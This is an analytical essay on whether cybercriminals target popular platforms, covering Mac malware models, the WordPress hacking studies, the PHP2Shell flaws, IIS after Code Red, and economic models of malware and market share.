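If no computer had antivirus software, the share of attackers choosing Macs would equal the Mac's share of computers, and neither platform would carry more risk than the other. With 80% detection on Windows and Macs at 5% of computers, about a fifth of attackers would choose Macs.

The share of attacks aimed at Macs was far below a fifth. Kaspersky had found practically no Mac malware in 2003 and about 250 instances by April 2012. SecurityWeek's *Mac OS Might not be as Attractive to Attackers*, from 2011, compared a hundred Mac samples with 50 million for Windows. Sample counts are a rough measure, but a gap that large suggests that something besides market size kept criminals away.

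The most likely candidate is the cost of learning a new platform, which O'Donnell acknowledged leaving out. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that writing malware for another operating system means acquiring new skills, new software and even new slang. With a fixed cost like this, the threshold is a number of Macs rather than a market share. Suppose a gang expects to infect 1% of Macs, as Flashback did, and to earn a dollar from each infected machine. With 60 million Macs in the world, it would make $600,000. If learning the platform costs a million dollars, the gang will wait until there are 100 million Macs.

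A criminal who could buy ready-made tools would not have to bear the whole cost of learning to attack a platform. Windows had a large trade in such tools, with separate businesses turning flaws into working exploits, assembling these into kits and renting out hijacked machines. SecurityWeek estimated that this trade had taken twenty years to develop. Antti Tikkanen of F-Secure said in 2012 that there was no real market in Mac malware, so attackers had to build their own. The first Mac kit, Weyland-Yutani Bot, had gone on sale only in 2011. Once a few criminals have learned to attack a platform, they can sell their tools, and others can start at lower cost. That could produce a fairly sudden rise in attacks, as O'Donnell predicted, but the timing would depend on when the trade began to grow quickly as well as on market share.

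It would also help to explain why the security researcher Charlie Miller, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the Mac "safer, but less secure". He compared the Mac to an unlocked farmhouse in the country, and Windows to a house with barred windows in a bad part of town.

O'Donnell also assumed that all machines were worth the same to attackers. He told Greenberg that this was a simplification, and that a computer controlling Iranian centrifuges is clearly worth more than a grandmother's PC. Even a smaller difference would change the threshold. If an average Mac were worth twice as much to a criminal as an average Windows machine, perhaps because its owner had more money, the threshold at an 80% detection rate would be 9.1%. The model would then have predicted Flashback's timing without any improvement in antivirus software. With so many quantities to adjust, we can't tell from one outbreak which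 of them mattered.

Critics of the market-share explanation also argue that the older Mac OS, which OS X replaced in 2001, had more viruses than OS X at a similar share, so OS X must have been safer for some other reason. The claim about share looks doubtful. Securelist called the 5% of 2011 a 15-year peak, so the older system had presumably held a larger share before the mid-1990s, while OS X spent most of its first decade below 5%. The claim about viruses is more plausible, because Kaspersky's count for 2003 was so low that a few dozen old viruses would exceed it. But many early viruses were written for amusement and spread on floppy disks, whereas O'Donnell's model concerns criminals who want money. A fair comparison would need infection rates for both systems and would have to account for this change in motive.

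### Attackers who avoid work

There is better evidence that fixed costs restrain attackers when they choose which flaws to exploit in software they already attack. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argued in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021) that a criminal with a working exploit will keep using it until it stops paying, because replacing it costs far more than maintaining it.

In their model there are *N* machines, and the attacker's current exploits work on a fraction *θ* of them. Owners patch at a rate *λ*, so after a time *t* the exploits still work on *Nθe*<sup>−*λt*</sup> machines. A new exploit costs *C*, would raise the fraction of machines within reach by Δ*θ*, and brings in revenue at a rate *r* per machine. The attacker discounts future income at a rate *δ*, and puts off the new exploit if

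*C* / (*rN*) > [*δ* / (*λ* + *δ*)] Δ*θ*.

If the new exploit attacks the same version of the same program as the old one, it adds no new machines, so Δ*θ* is zero and any cost is enough reason to wait. The model therefore predicts that criminals will use only one exploit per version of a program.

They tested this on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, each followed for up to three years. The data contained about 2.3 million entries, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one. In every category of software, the later attack most often used the same flaw as the earlier one. Attacks on a different flaw in the same version were the rarest kind for browser plug-ins, as the model predicted, but the results for server software were mixed.

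Internet Explorer was an exception to the rule, since attackers often used two different flaws in the same version. A single pair of flaws accounted for this. The published exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to write. The exception therefore supports the argument about attackers' effort, although the authors found this explanation only after looking at the result.

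Attackers were slow to change exploits. Allodi and colleagues found that a later attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit. An earlier version of the study, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the life of an exploit at two years.

This pattern has other possible explanations. Allodi and colleagues mention that only a few people may have the skill to write exploits, in which case attackers would lack new exploits rather than be reluctant to work. Symantec's data also include only attacks that its software recognised. New exploits are the most likely to escape detection, which would make attackers seem more reluctant to adopt them than they are. The statistical model accounts for only about 10% of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks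 hit.

The study did not examine how attackers choose between platforms, and its data were poorly suited to the question. Farrow noted that a Symantec researcher who presented the same data at a 2012 workshop had little to say about Macs, because few Mac users had the software that collected them. But the inequality can be extended to a second platform. For a criminal who attacks only Windows, a Mac exploit raises the fraction of machines within reach by at most the Mac's share. He should wait if that share is small or the cost is high, but a smaller share is enough as the total number of computers grows. The resulting threshold is like O'Donnell's but depends on costs rather than on the quality of Windows antivirus software. It also fits the years of delay that O'Donnell's corrected figure does not explain.

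### Macs in 2026

Macs have now reached O'Donnell's original threshold. In September 2026, Windows had 76.4% of desktop use and Apple had about 16.8%, according to figures from the web-traffic company StatCounter reported in Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*. The Mac share is 18% if we count only Windows and Macs, as O'Donnell did.

These figures measure page views rather than machines, and they can be badly wrong. In June StatCounter classed a large amount of traffic as "unknown", and Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* (2026) reported a Windows share of 56.55%. StatCounter later corrected that figure by more than 15 percentage points. But even allowing generously for error, Macs' share is far above the 6.5% that Greenberg calculated, so the model implies that criminals should have abandoned Windows.

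Surfshark's *92% of malware detections in 2026 were on Windows devices* (2026) implied a relative risk of 5.9 for Windows compared with Macs among the company's customers, who are about twice as likely to use a Mac as desktop users in general. Surfshark (2025) had instead compared detections with Windows' share of the whole market, a method that would reduce the 2026 relative risk to about 2.5. The higher figure is sounder because only customers' machines can produce detections, but Surfshark's customers may not be typical of either platform.

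In contrast, Kaspersky's *macOS users face more cyber threats than Windows users* (2026) reports that 12% of Mac users had suffered a malware infection, compared with 9% of Windows users, a relative risk of 0.75 for Windows. Kaspersky surveyed 7,200 people in 18 countries, not including the United States. People often don't know they have malware, and Kaspersky sells antivirus software for Macs. The announcement gives the same two percentages for phishing victims, so it may have described one result in two ways.

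Both companies could be right, since detections include failed attacks and the survey covered infections. If Windows users encountered malware 5.9 times as often as Mac users but were infected only 0.75 times as often, an attack that reached a Mac must have been about eight times as likely to succeed. That would fit O'Donnell's picture of a platform with weak defences and few attackers. But the estimate combines data from two unrelated groups of users and relies on what people remember, so this is only a possibility. In the same survey, 35% of Mac users and 42% of Windows users had installed security software, a much smaller gap than the all-or-nothing difference O'Donnell assumed.

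Mac malware has grown. The number of new samples nearly tripled in 2018 alone, according to AV-TEST. Much of the recent growth is in infostealers, programs that send passwords and other valuable data to criminals. AV-TEST's *Malware protection under MacOS Tahoe 26.3* (2026) attributes their rise in recent months to the market for stolen data. AV-TEST tests antivirus products but does not sell them, so it is more disinterested than most sources.

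The most detailed figures come from *Mac Security 360* (2026) by Jamf, a company that sells software for managing Macs, which draws on more than 150,000 devices. According to 9to5Mac, trojans rose from 16.6% of Jamf's Mac detections in 2024 to 50.3% in 2025, and one program, Atomic Stealer, accounted for 77% of those trojan detections, or about 39% of everything Jamf detected. The rise may be partly due to labeling, because Jamf's most common type in 2024 was infostealers, and Atomic Stealer could belong in either category. *Atomic macOS Stealer leads sensitive data theft on macOS*, from the antivirus company Sophos, classes stealers separately and finds that they make up more than half of Sophos' Mac detections. It also finds that ordinary malware still hits Macs less than Windows. Both companies' figures are shares of detections, so they don't show what fraction of Macs have been infected.

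Jamf's *Security 360* (2026) reports that many developers now offer infostealers as a service, so a criminal can rent one without learning to write software for Macs. Tikkanen found no such market in 2012. It has grown as the number of Macs has risen. Objective-See, a site that catalogues new Mac malware every year, cites an estimate that the Mac's market share grew by 60% in three years, and describes malware as following the same trend.

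Attackers seem to have moved towards Macs as Macs became more common, but gradually and without abandoning Windows. Other things changed at the same time. Galov cites a survey in which 32.9% of professional software developers used Macs for work, about twice the Mac's share of all desktops. A developer's passwords can give access to a whole company's systems, so criminals may target Macs as much because of who uses them as because of how many there are. Jamf also reports campaigns against Macs that resemble the work of North Korean groups, which can choose victims for their value.

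### Android and iOS

Phones seem to offer a second comparison. In September 2026 Android had 69.2% of mobile use, about 2.2 times the 30.8% held by Apple's iOS. In O'Donnell's model, criminals would prefer iPhones only if their attacks succeeded more than about 2.2 times as often on iPhones as on Android phones.

Attacks on iPhones probably succeed less often than attacks on Android phones. Android lets users install apps from outside the official store, whereas Apple has traditionally required iPhone apps to come through its own store, where it screens them. A criminal can reach Android users by persuading them to install a harmful app, but would have to get the same app past Apple's checks to reach most iPhone users. Android's larger market share and its openness would both attract criminals, so a higher infection rate there would not show which had drawn them. Comparing phones that run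 the same system under different rules about outside apps would test the effect of openness better, because the platform's share would be the same for all of them.

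## WordPress and the risk per website

Most infection figures for Macs and phones come from companies that see only their own customers' devices. Websites are easier to study because they are public, and a researcher who visits one can often tell what software it runs. Researchers can therefore compare hacked sites with a random sample of all sites and estimate the risk per site on each platform.

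Many sites run a content management system, a program that lets people publish web pages without writing code. WordPress is by far the most common. In 2014 the computer scientists Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore published a study of whether criminals are more likely to hack a site if it runs a more common system.

### Comparing hacked sites with a random sample

The study used the case-control method from epidemiology. To find the causes of a rare disease, a researcher compares people who have it with similar people who don't, and looks for habits that are more common among the patients. Here the method was used to look for software that was more common among hacked websites.

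Vasek and Moore drew a comparison group of 210,496 addresses at random from the list of all .com domains in January 2013. They took the hacked sites from two sources. Reports of phishing pages from late 2012 and early 2013 yielded about 12,700 .com domains. An industry survey had found that 94% of the domains used for phishing in that period were hacked sites rather than ones registered by criminals. About 6,200 more came from a project that ran web searches for 218 drug-related terms and recorded sites that secretly redirected visitors to unlicensed pharmacies.

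Among the phishing sites, 2,673 ran WordPress and 8,747 ran no content management system. In the random sample the numbers were 13,101 and 190,305. The odds ratio for WordPress is therefore

(2,673 / 13,101) / (8,747 / 190,305) ≈ 4.4.

A larger random sample would raise 13,101 and 190,305 in the same proportion and leave the odds ratio unchanged. For the same reason, we can't use this method to find what fraction of WordPress sites criminals hacked. But because the comparison group is a random sample of sites, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk.

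| System | Sites in the random sample | Odds ratio, phishing | Odds ratio, pharmacy redirects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190,305 | 1 | 1 |
| WordPress | 13,101 | 4.4 | 17.2 |
| Joomla | 3,384 | 7.1 | 24.0 |
| Drupal | 1,279 | 0.8* | 6.6 |
| Blogger | 637 | 0.3 | 1.1* |
| Homestead | 607 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| TYPO3 | 481 | 0.1 | 4.2 |
| Zen Cart | 149 | 4.8 | 2.4* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from 1.

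Moore (2016), in *A scientific approach to fighting web-based cybercrime*, gives almost the same ratios from a later version of the study.

The comparison with sites that run no system probably exaggerates the danger of WordPress. About 90% of the random sample ran none, and many of those addresses were presumably placeholder pages with nothing on them to hack. Comparing WordPress with the other six systems is more informative. WordPress had about two-thirds of the sites that ran any of the seven, but its sites were only slightly more likely to be hacked than those on the other six combined, with odds ratios of 1.1 for phishing and 1.2 for pharmacy redirects.

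That result depends heavily on Joomla, which had a quarter as many sites as WordPress and a higher risk on both measures. Without Joomla, the ratios for WordPress rise to about 7 and 5. Zen Cart, a program for online shops, was as risky as WordPress for phishing, even though WordPress had nearly 90 times as many sites. However, the Zen Cart risk figure comes from only 33 hacked sites.

A smaller study the following year ranked the systems differently. Wadleigh (2015), in *Tracking How Cybercriminals Compromise Websites to Sell Counterfeit Goods*, searched Google for luxury brands and checked which results redirected shoppers to fake stores. The odds ratio was 3.8 for Drupal, 2.5 for Joomla and about 2 for WordPress, so the most common of the three had the lowest risk. But the 44,655 search results came from only 8,518 domain names, and a few hacked sites that appeared many times could have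 shifted the ratios.

### A direct test of market share

Vasek and Moore also tested market share itself. They used a regression to estimate how the odds that a site had been hacked changed with the number of servers running its content management system, controlling for its web server software, its country and some signs of how carefully its owner ran it. Each doubling in the number of servers raised the odds of phishing by 9%. It raised the odds of pharmacy redirects by 2%, which could easily have been chance.

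Any increase is notable because these are odds per site, not counts of hacked sites. But the effect is small. At 9% per doubling, a site on a system with 100 times as many sites as another would have only about 1.8 times the odds of being hacked.

The result is also less certain than the statistics make it look. The regression used thousands of websites, but the researchers could recognise only 12 systems, so there were at most 12 different market shares to compare. Some of the less common systems also differed from WordPress in ways unrelated to popularity. For example, Google runs Blogger on its own machines, so Blogger's users don't have to maintain a server. Moore describes the safer systems as both less popular and less customisable, and either property could explain their safety.

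Popularity was more clearly linked to the number of exploits available. Vasek and Moore counted the entries for 52 content management systems in a public database of working exploits. Each doubling in the number of servers running a system was associated with about 56% more exploits. A site on a popular system therefore faces more ready-made attacks than a site on a rare one. But market share accounted for only 23% of the variation, and the exploits could have come from researchers as well as criminals.

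The results for web servers fit the popularity rule badly. Relative to sites on Microsoft's IIS, Apache sites had an odds ratio of 5.4 for phishing and 14.1 for pharmacy redirects. Apache was about twice as common as IIS, so its higher odds agree with the rule. But Nginx, a newer server, had fewer than a quarter as many sites as IIS, yet its odds ratios were also higher, at 2.2 and 8.6. IIS, the target of Code Red, had become the safest of the three by this measure.

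Placeholder pages running on IIS probably don't explain this. When Vasek and Moore looked only at sites with a content management system, which are unlikely to be placeholders, the odds for Apache were still more than four times those for IIS. More likely, attackers were breaking in through web applications rather than the web server. WordPress, Joomla and many other web applications are written in the programming language PHP and usually run on Apache or Nginx, so an attacker who exploits one of these applications will hack many Apache servers without using any flaw in Apache.

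### Why old versions seemed safer

Vasek and Moore found that the older the version of WordPress a site ran, the less likely the site was to have been hacked, even though security experts tell site owners to install updates promptly to repair known flaws. Each doubling in the number of servers running a version raised the odds of phishing by 20%, more than twice the effect of market share between systems.

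They explained this by popularity. Most WordPress sites ran a recent version, so an attacker who wanted many victims would write an exploit for that version, even if older ones had more flaws. The Red Queen hypothesis predicts the same pattern. Comparing versions of WordPress has an advantage over comparing WordPress with Joomla, because every site runs the same program, with similar features and similar kinds of owner.

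This result has a serious timing problem, though. The newest version in the study, 3.5.1, came out in late January 2013, after the last of the phishing and pharmacy reports. Any hacked site that Vasek and Moore recorded as running 3.5.1 must have updated after somebody reported it. Owners who discover a hack often update their software as part of the clean-up. That would make hacked sites look more up to date than they were when the attacker broke in, and could produce the result even if attackers had no preference between versions. Vasek and Moore acknowledge that some sites may have changed their software before they could check it.

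Recent versions were also the popular ones, so the effects of popularity and newness are hard to separate in the data. Old versions often survive on neglected sites with few visitors, which are worth less to a criminal who needs traffic from search engines.

Vasek and Moore also found that WordPress sites that hid their version number were more likely to host phishing pages. They suggest that the owners of these sites missed the automatic reminders to update that WordPress and Google send. This explanation assumes that updating protects a site, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that updating makes it a bigger target. Both could be true if updates fix flaws that matter and attackers still concentrate on recent versions, but the study doesn't measure the net effect, so it gives owners no good reason to leave their sites out of date.

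### Counting the sites that needed cleaning

The security company Sucuri cleans up hacked websites, and its counts make WordPress look far worse than Vasek and Moore's data do. ITPro's *90% of hacked CMS sites in 2018 were powered by WordPress* reports that Sucuri analysed 18,302 infected sites that year. Magento, a system for online shops, made up 4.6% of the hacked sites and Joomla 4.3%. WordPress had roughly 60% of the market for content management systems. If Sucuri's sites were a fair sample of all hacked sites, the relative risk of WordPress would be

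(0.90 / 0.60) / (0.10 / 0.40) = 6.

The hacked sites in Sucuri's counts are probably not a fair sample, because their owners went to Sucuri for help. Someone who chose WordPress to avoid technical work may be more likely to hire a cleaning service than a company with its own Magento developers. A firm that WordPress users recommend to one another will also see more WordPress sites. If the owner of a hacked WordPress site were six times as likely to go to Sucuri as the owner of another hacked site, the true relative risk would be 1. Sucuri's *Website Hack Trend Report 2018* warns that its counts reflect the popularity of each system and don't imply that any is more or less secure.

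The change from year to year is harder to explain with a simple popularity rule. WordPress made up 83% of Sucuri's hacked sites in 2017, so its relative risk, calculated this way, was about 3.3. That risk had almost doubled in a year while market share stayed about the same, so market share can't be the cause. Attackers may have found a good new exploit for WordPress, other systems may have become safer, or Sucuri may have gained more WordPress customers.

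In an earlier report, Sucuri found that 56% of the hacked WordPress sites it had examined were running out-of-date software, compared with 85% for Joomla, 81% for Drupal and 97% for Magento. These figures alone can't show whether old software makes a site more likely to be hacked, because they don't include the share of all sites that were out of date. If 97% of all Magento sites were out of date, the hacked ones would be typical. Vasek and Moore had a random sample of sites, so they could check whether outdated sites were hacked more often than others.

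### Plugins as the shared software

Two WordPress sites may run quite different software. Owners add features such as contact forms, shops and photo galleries by installing plugins, small programs that mostly come from outside developers. A flaw in a plugin exposes only the sites that use it, so the share that matters to an attacker exploiting that flaw is the plugin's rather than WordPress's.

Ruohonen (2019), in *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins*, writes that many of the well-known risks had moved in recent years from WordPress itself to its plugins and themes. The official site offered more than 55,000 plugins at the time. He found 2,629 known vulnerabilities listed in a specialist database. They affected 1,657 plugins, or about 3% of those on offer.

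Ruohonen then asked whether popular plugins had more known flaws. Among plugins with at least one known flaw, those with more than 100,000 installations were about 45 percentage points more likely to have several than those with fewer than 100, after allowing for how recently their developers had updated them and a few other differences. He attributes this to people having little incentive to search for flaws in a plugin that hardly anyone uses. This supports the idea that popularity attracts people who look for flaws, but many of those people are researchers who report what they find. Finding more flaws could even make a popular plugin safer, if its developers fix them and users install the fixes.

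In its earlier report, Sucuri traced a quarter of attackers' routes into WordPress sites to three plugins. A plugin used by a minority of WordPress sites can offer as many targets as a rival system. In Vasek and Moore's random sample, a plugin on 26% of the WordPress sites would have been as common as Joomla.

Wadleigh checked the same hacked sites and random sample for the 50 most common plugins. WordPress sites with at least one of them had about 22% higher odds of being hacked than those with none. For Joomla's 50 most common extensions, the increase was 54%. The odds also tended to rise with the number of plugins, and sites with ten or more of the top 50 were about twice as likely to be hacked as sites with none. These increases may have little to do with popularity, because every extra plugin, common or rare, gives an attacker more code to exploit. A proper test would compare sites with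 common plugins to sites with the same number of rare ones.

Of the 50 individual plugins, 15 were associated with higher odds of a hack and four with lower odds. One of the four was TimThumb, an image-resizing script whose flaw had led to widespread hacking in August 2011. Perhaps the sites that still used it by 2013 had fixed the flaw, or attackers had moved on to something else.

Wadleigh could read the version numbers of 19 plugins. For 14 of them, sites with the current version were hacked more often than sites with an old one. He too suggested that the current version drew attackers because more people used it. But these were the same hacked sites, examined after they had been hacked, so owners who updated their plugins while cleaning up could have produced this result too.

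### What the hosting company controls

Many owners of small websites rent space on a server shared with hundreds of other sites. The hosting company usually chooses the operating system, the web server and the version of PHP, while each customer maintains a content management system and its plugins. An attacker who takes over the server can reach every site on it, including those that run different content management systems.

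Vasek and Moore found that, among sites with a content management system, shared hosting multiplied the odds of phishing by 2.6 but reduced the odds of a pharmacy redirect by about 80%. A phisher can put a fake bank page on almost any site, so a server with hundreds of sites is convenient. The pharmacy gangs wanted sites that ranked high in search results, and those seldom used shared hosting. They chose victims by their value, as did the attackers who put effort into attacking firewalls and other uncommon business products.

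In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2017) studied 1,259 shared hosting providers to find out how much software security explains differences between hosts. They combined 15 indicators, such as whether software was up to date, into four measures of security effort. Providers had a significant influence on two of these measures, which covered the server's basic software and the web applications running on it. So hosts affect the patching even of programs that customers are supposed to maintain themselves.

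Together, the four measures explained between 10% and 19% of the variation in phishing and malware among providers, after allowing for their size. Much of the rest may be unexplained because the measures are crude, and chance must play a part. Even so, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues estimated that a provider moving from the worst tenth to the best tenth in application security would have about a quarter as many phishing incidents. That difference is far larger than the effect Vasek and Moore found for a doubling of market share. If the users of two content management systems favoured different hosts, a comparison of the systems could easily mistake the effect of the hosts for an effect of the software.

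### PHP2Shell

Two flaws in PHP, the language used by WordPress and most of its rivals, came to light in October 2026. Researchers named them PHP2Shell. An attacker who exploited them could run code on the server without logging in. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) pointed out that sites built on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla might all be exposed because they run on PHP. An owner who had moved from WordPress to a rarer system for safety would have gained no protection from these flaws unless the new system used another language. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected early reports, including an estimate that PHP underlies 70% of websites.

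Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts PHP2Shell among several flaws that AI discovered. Technical details leaked before PHP's developers released a fix. One report Tsai collected passed on warnings that owners should consider taking their sites offline until they could install the fix, and some sites went into maintenance mode. The developers released the fixed versions on 21 October, and Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, reports mass patching around the world.

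Attackers started before the patch was released. Amazon dated one attempt on its decoy servers to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes attempts on another set of decoys over about two days. The first suspicious request arrived 16 hours before the patch, and all the attempts came from only nine Internet addresses. The decoys could record attempts but could not be hacked, so they don't show how often the exploit worked.

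Reports differ on the scale of the attacks. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, wrote on 22 October that mass activity had begun shortly after the fixes came out. But SC Media UK's headline was *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both accounts could be right if most of the early activity was scanning or failed attempts. By December, Irei was asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction.

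PHP2Shell suggests that a large installed share isn't enough to bring on a wave of successful attacks. The flaws were severe, the details had leaked, and the number of potential victims was enormous, but no such wave followed. Emergency patching and taking sites offline probably prevented some attacks. The exploit may also have been hard to use. The flaws involved errors in how PHP handles memory, and the busiest attacker OffSeq recorded sent a rapid series of requests of different sizes, perhaps because he didn't know which would work. The Slapper worm of 2002 had a similar problem with different builds of the same software.

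Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that PHP, despite its popularity, had only a small group of maintainers, and that they had known about one of the problems for two years. Users therefore can't assume that a common platform will be repaired promptly.

According to OffSeq, the flaws affected every PHP release from 5.4.0, which dates from 2012, to 8.5.11, so running an old version did not protect a site. The official fixes covered only version 8.2 and later, though source code was available to repair three older series. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. Vasek and Moore thought that old WordPress sites escaped attack because few others shared their version. But a site on an old version of PHP still shared these flaws with most of the web, and its owner might have had no official update to install.

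## Whether attacks shrink the dominant platform: web servers after Code Red

Red Queen dynamics require the attacked type to decline, which for a web server means its owners have to replace it. Many people expected this to happen in the autumn of 2001. Code Red had attacked Microsoft's web server, IIS, in July and August, and another worm, Nimda, followed in September. The research firm Gartner told companies hit by both to look for alternatives immediately, according to Bekker (2001), in *Gartner*. Its analyst John Pescatore suggested Apache or iPlanet, a commercial server. He expected worms to keep attacking IIS until Microsoft had completely rewritten it, which he thought would take until at least the end of 2002.

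Pescatore's reasons, quoted in *Abandon IIS?* (Cherry, 2001), were that the rival servers had much better security records and were "not under active attack" by most writers of viruses and worms. The second reason is an argument for moving to whatever attackers neglect. If enough owners had acted on it, the attacks would have reduced IIS's share.

Some owners also had a financial reason to leave IIS. eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reports that before Code Red, one insurer had already begun to charge clients who used IIS up to 15% more.

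### What happened to IIS's share

Each month, Netcraft published web server shares for all websites and for active websites only. The active figures left out most parked domains and placeholder pages.

| 2001 | Microsoft, all sites | Apache, all sites | Microsoft, active sites | Apache, active sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 25.9% | 58.7% | 27.9% | 60.5% |
| August | 26.5% | 58.1% | 28.3% | 60.3% |
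| September | 27.5% | 59.5% | 30.0% | 60.9% |
| October | 29.0% | 56.9% | 28.5% | 61.4% |
| November | 29.7% | 56.8% | 26.4% | 61.9% |
| December | 30.8% | 56.5% | 26.6% | 63.3% |

Microsoft's share of all sites rose every month. The number of sites on its software grew by 38% between July and December, while the number on Apache grew by 12%. Microsoft's share of active sites rose until September, then fell, and ended the year 1.3 percentage points below its July level.

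Neither trend is strong evidence about the effect of the worms. In its December review, Netcraft (2001) attributed the rise in all sites mainly to a few large hosting companies that used IIS. It attributed the October and November drops in active sites mainly to Homestead, a host of free websites that cut off many of its users in the hope that they would pay. Microsoft lost about 599,000 active sites in those two months. Adding back only half of them would put its December share at 28.2%, slightly above July's.

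Netcraft also looked at individual sites. By September, about 150,000 IIS sites on 80,000 addresses had vanished from the web, but only around 2,000 of those addresses now ran a competing server (Bekker, in *Netcraft*). The company thought that most owners had taken their sites down or blocked outside access to them. It cautioned that a replacement server may have a different address, so the true number of switchers was probably higher than 2,000 (quoted in Smith, 2001).

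The vanished sites are the closest equivalent here to hosts removed by a parasite, but they were too few to matter. Thurrott (2001), in *Netcraft*, reports that more than a million new Windows-based sites appeared in the same month. IIS also lost about 280,000 sites when the hosting company Webjump closed. Middleton (2001), in *80,000 Microsoft IIS servers "disappear" from the Internet*, blamed the closure on the worms, but Netcraft's December review listed Webjump among the free hosts in trouble because advertising income had fallen.

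More owners switched after Nimda. The *October 2001 Netcraft Web Server Survey* (Prettejohn, 2001) counted 131,417 sites that had moved from IIS to other servers in a month, or about 1.5% of all IIS sites. Most went to Apache. Over the same month, the total number of IIS sites grew by 712,000. Some sites also moved the other way, including the British royal family's, which changed from Linux to IIS that autumn.

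IIS's share of all sites later fell slightly, to 30.3% in January 2002, but Prettejohn (2002), in *January 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*, did not consider the fall significant. By October its share was 28.9%, still three points higher than when Code Red struck, according to Prettejohn (2002) in *The October 2002 Netcraft Web Server Survey*. IIS might have grown faster without the worms, and we can't test that, but the mass departure that people had predicted didn't happen.

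IIS is an awkward test of the theory in one respect, because Apache had more than twice as many sites. If IIS owners had switched to Apache, the market by sites would have become more concentrated. Windows led only in Netcraft's count of computers, which would be the better measure here. But judging by the Windows 2000 figures that Thurrott quotes from it, the count Netcraft published in September seems to date from June, which is too early to show the effect of the worms.

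### Why owners stayed

Patching was much easier than switching. Microsoft released its first cumulative patch for IIS that summer, which fixed many old flaws at once. In Netcraft's tests of secure IIS sites, the proportion open to Code Red had fallen steeply by August, and was zero in September and 2.5% in October. Unlike a snail, whose resistance to its parasite is fixed by the clone it belongs to, a server can become resistant to a worm and still run IIS.

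Owners who patched were not necessarily safe. In October, 11% of the sites Netcraft tested still had a back door of the kind earlier worms had installed, and more sites had Microsoft's sample pages and scripts in place than in July. Netcraft thought most website owners gave security a low priority except just after an incident. If that is right, owners who leave Microsoft's server software because of an attack will decide to do so within a few weeks of it.

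Switching was also expensive. Many IIS sites used ASP, Microsoft's system for generating web pages, and would have needed new software or a rewrite to run on another server. Rival vendors tried to reduce this cost. The makers of iPlanet cut their price for IIS users and included a program that could run ASP, while another vendor, Zeus, suggested placing its server in front of IIS as a shield. Only about 3,200 of the 131,417 sites that left IIS went to Zeus or to iPlanet's Netscape server. Most of the rest chose Apache, which had no such campaign.

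Switching did not guarantee safety either. A Microsoft spokesman told eWeek that Nimda had not harmed customers who had installed every recommended patch. The insurer that charged more for IIS had found that administrators of open-source systems were better trained and stayed longer in their jobs. A company whose administrators fell behind on patches would have had the same administrators after switching to Apache. Pescatore, by contrast, argued that anybody hit by Nimda had shown they couldn't keep up with patching IIS, and so needed a product with fewer patches.

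### A model in which users can leave

*Malware and Market Share*, a 2016 draft by the economist Daniel Arce, models what should happen when users can respond to attacks by changing platform, whereas O'Donnell's model of Mac malware took market shares as given. In Arce's model, users choose between two platforms and attackers choose which of the two to attack.

Let *s* be the first platform's share of users, and let *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> be the chances that an attack on each platform succeeds. Market share affects the attacker's income twice. It is the chance that a user has chosen the platform he attacks, and it is also the size of the prize, because malware on a bigger network can spread further. His expected gain is therefore *v*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sup>2</sup> from the first platform and *v*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup> from the second. Attackers will divide themselves between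 the two only if both pay the same:

*v*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sup>2</sup> = *v*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *s*)<sup>2</sup>.

Rearranging and taking the square root gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = √(*v*<sub>2</sub> / *v*<sub>1</sub>).

The left side is the first platform's relative market share, meaning its share divided by its rival's. If the rival is four times as vulnerable, the first platform has twice as many users, a split of 67% to 33%. For the first platform to have three times as many users, the rival would have to be nine times as vulnerable. The draft's abstract calls the square root the platform's "market share", which would be 200% in the first example. *Malware and market share* (Arce 2018), the published version, keeps the result.

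The square root comes from counting market share twice. If share were counted only once, as in O'Donnell's formula, a rival four times as vulnerable would lead to a 4 to 1 split.

More seriously, the example breaks one of the draft's own conditions. Arce measures the benefit of using a platform by its relative market share, and users lose that benefit if an attack succeeds. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time on the first platform and 80% on the second. At a 2 to 1 split, the benefit is 2 on the first platform and 0.5 on the second. Even if every attacker chose the first platform, its users could expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so nobody would have a reason to use the second, as Arce assumes some users do, and the market would not stay divided. Under his inequalities, users can have such a reason only if neither platform is twice as vulnerable as the other, and the larger platform can then have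 at most about 59% of the market.

The model therefore can't describe the desktop market, which is one of its intended subjects. Arce cites shares of 91% for Windows and 7.5% for the Mac. By the formula, Macs would have to be about 147 times as vulnerable as Windows, far outside the range in which the formula holds.

Within that range, the model predicts that the platform with better security can be riskier to use than its rival. Suppose both platforms stop half of all attacks, so that users and attackers divide equally between them. If the first platform improves and stops 55%, its share of users rises only to 51.3%, but its share of attackers rises to 61%. Its risk relative to its rival rises from 1 to about 1.3. Its users accept the extra risk because they value the larger network.

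Arce derives this negative frequency dependence and the market shares, but he assumes the quality of each platform's defences, the value users place on a large network and attackers' preference for large targets. The model therefore shows what follows if attackers prefer common platforms, but it isn't evidence that they do.

The model also contains something like the Red Queen's chase. When attackers concentrate on one platform, users do better on the other. Attackers then do better to follow them, which gives users a reason to go back. But Arce solves only for the point where nobody gains by switching. He doesn't show whether a market would settle there or keep cycling. In 2001, few IIS owners took even the first step of switching to another platform.

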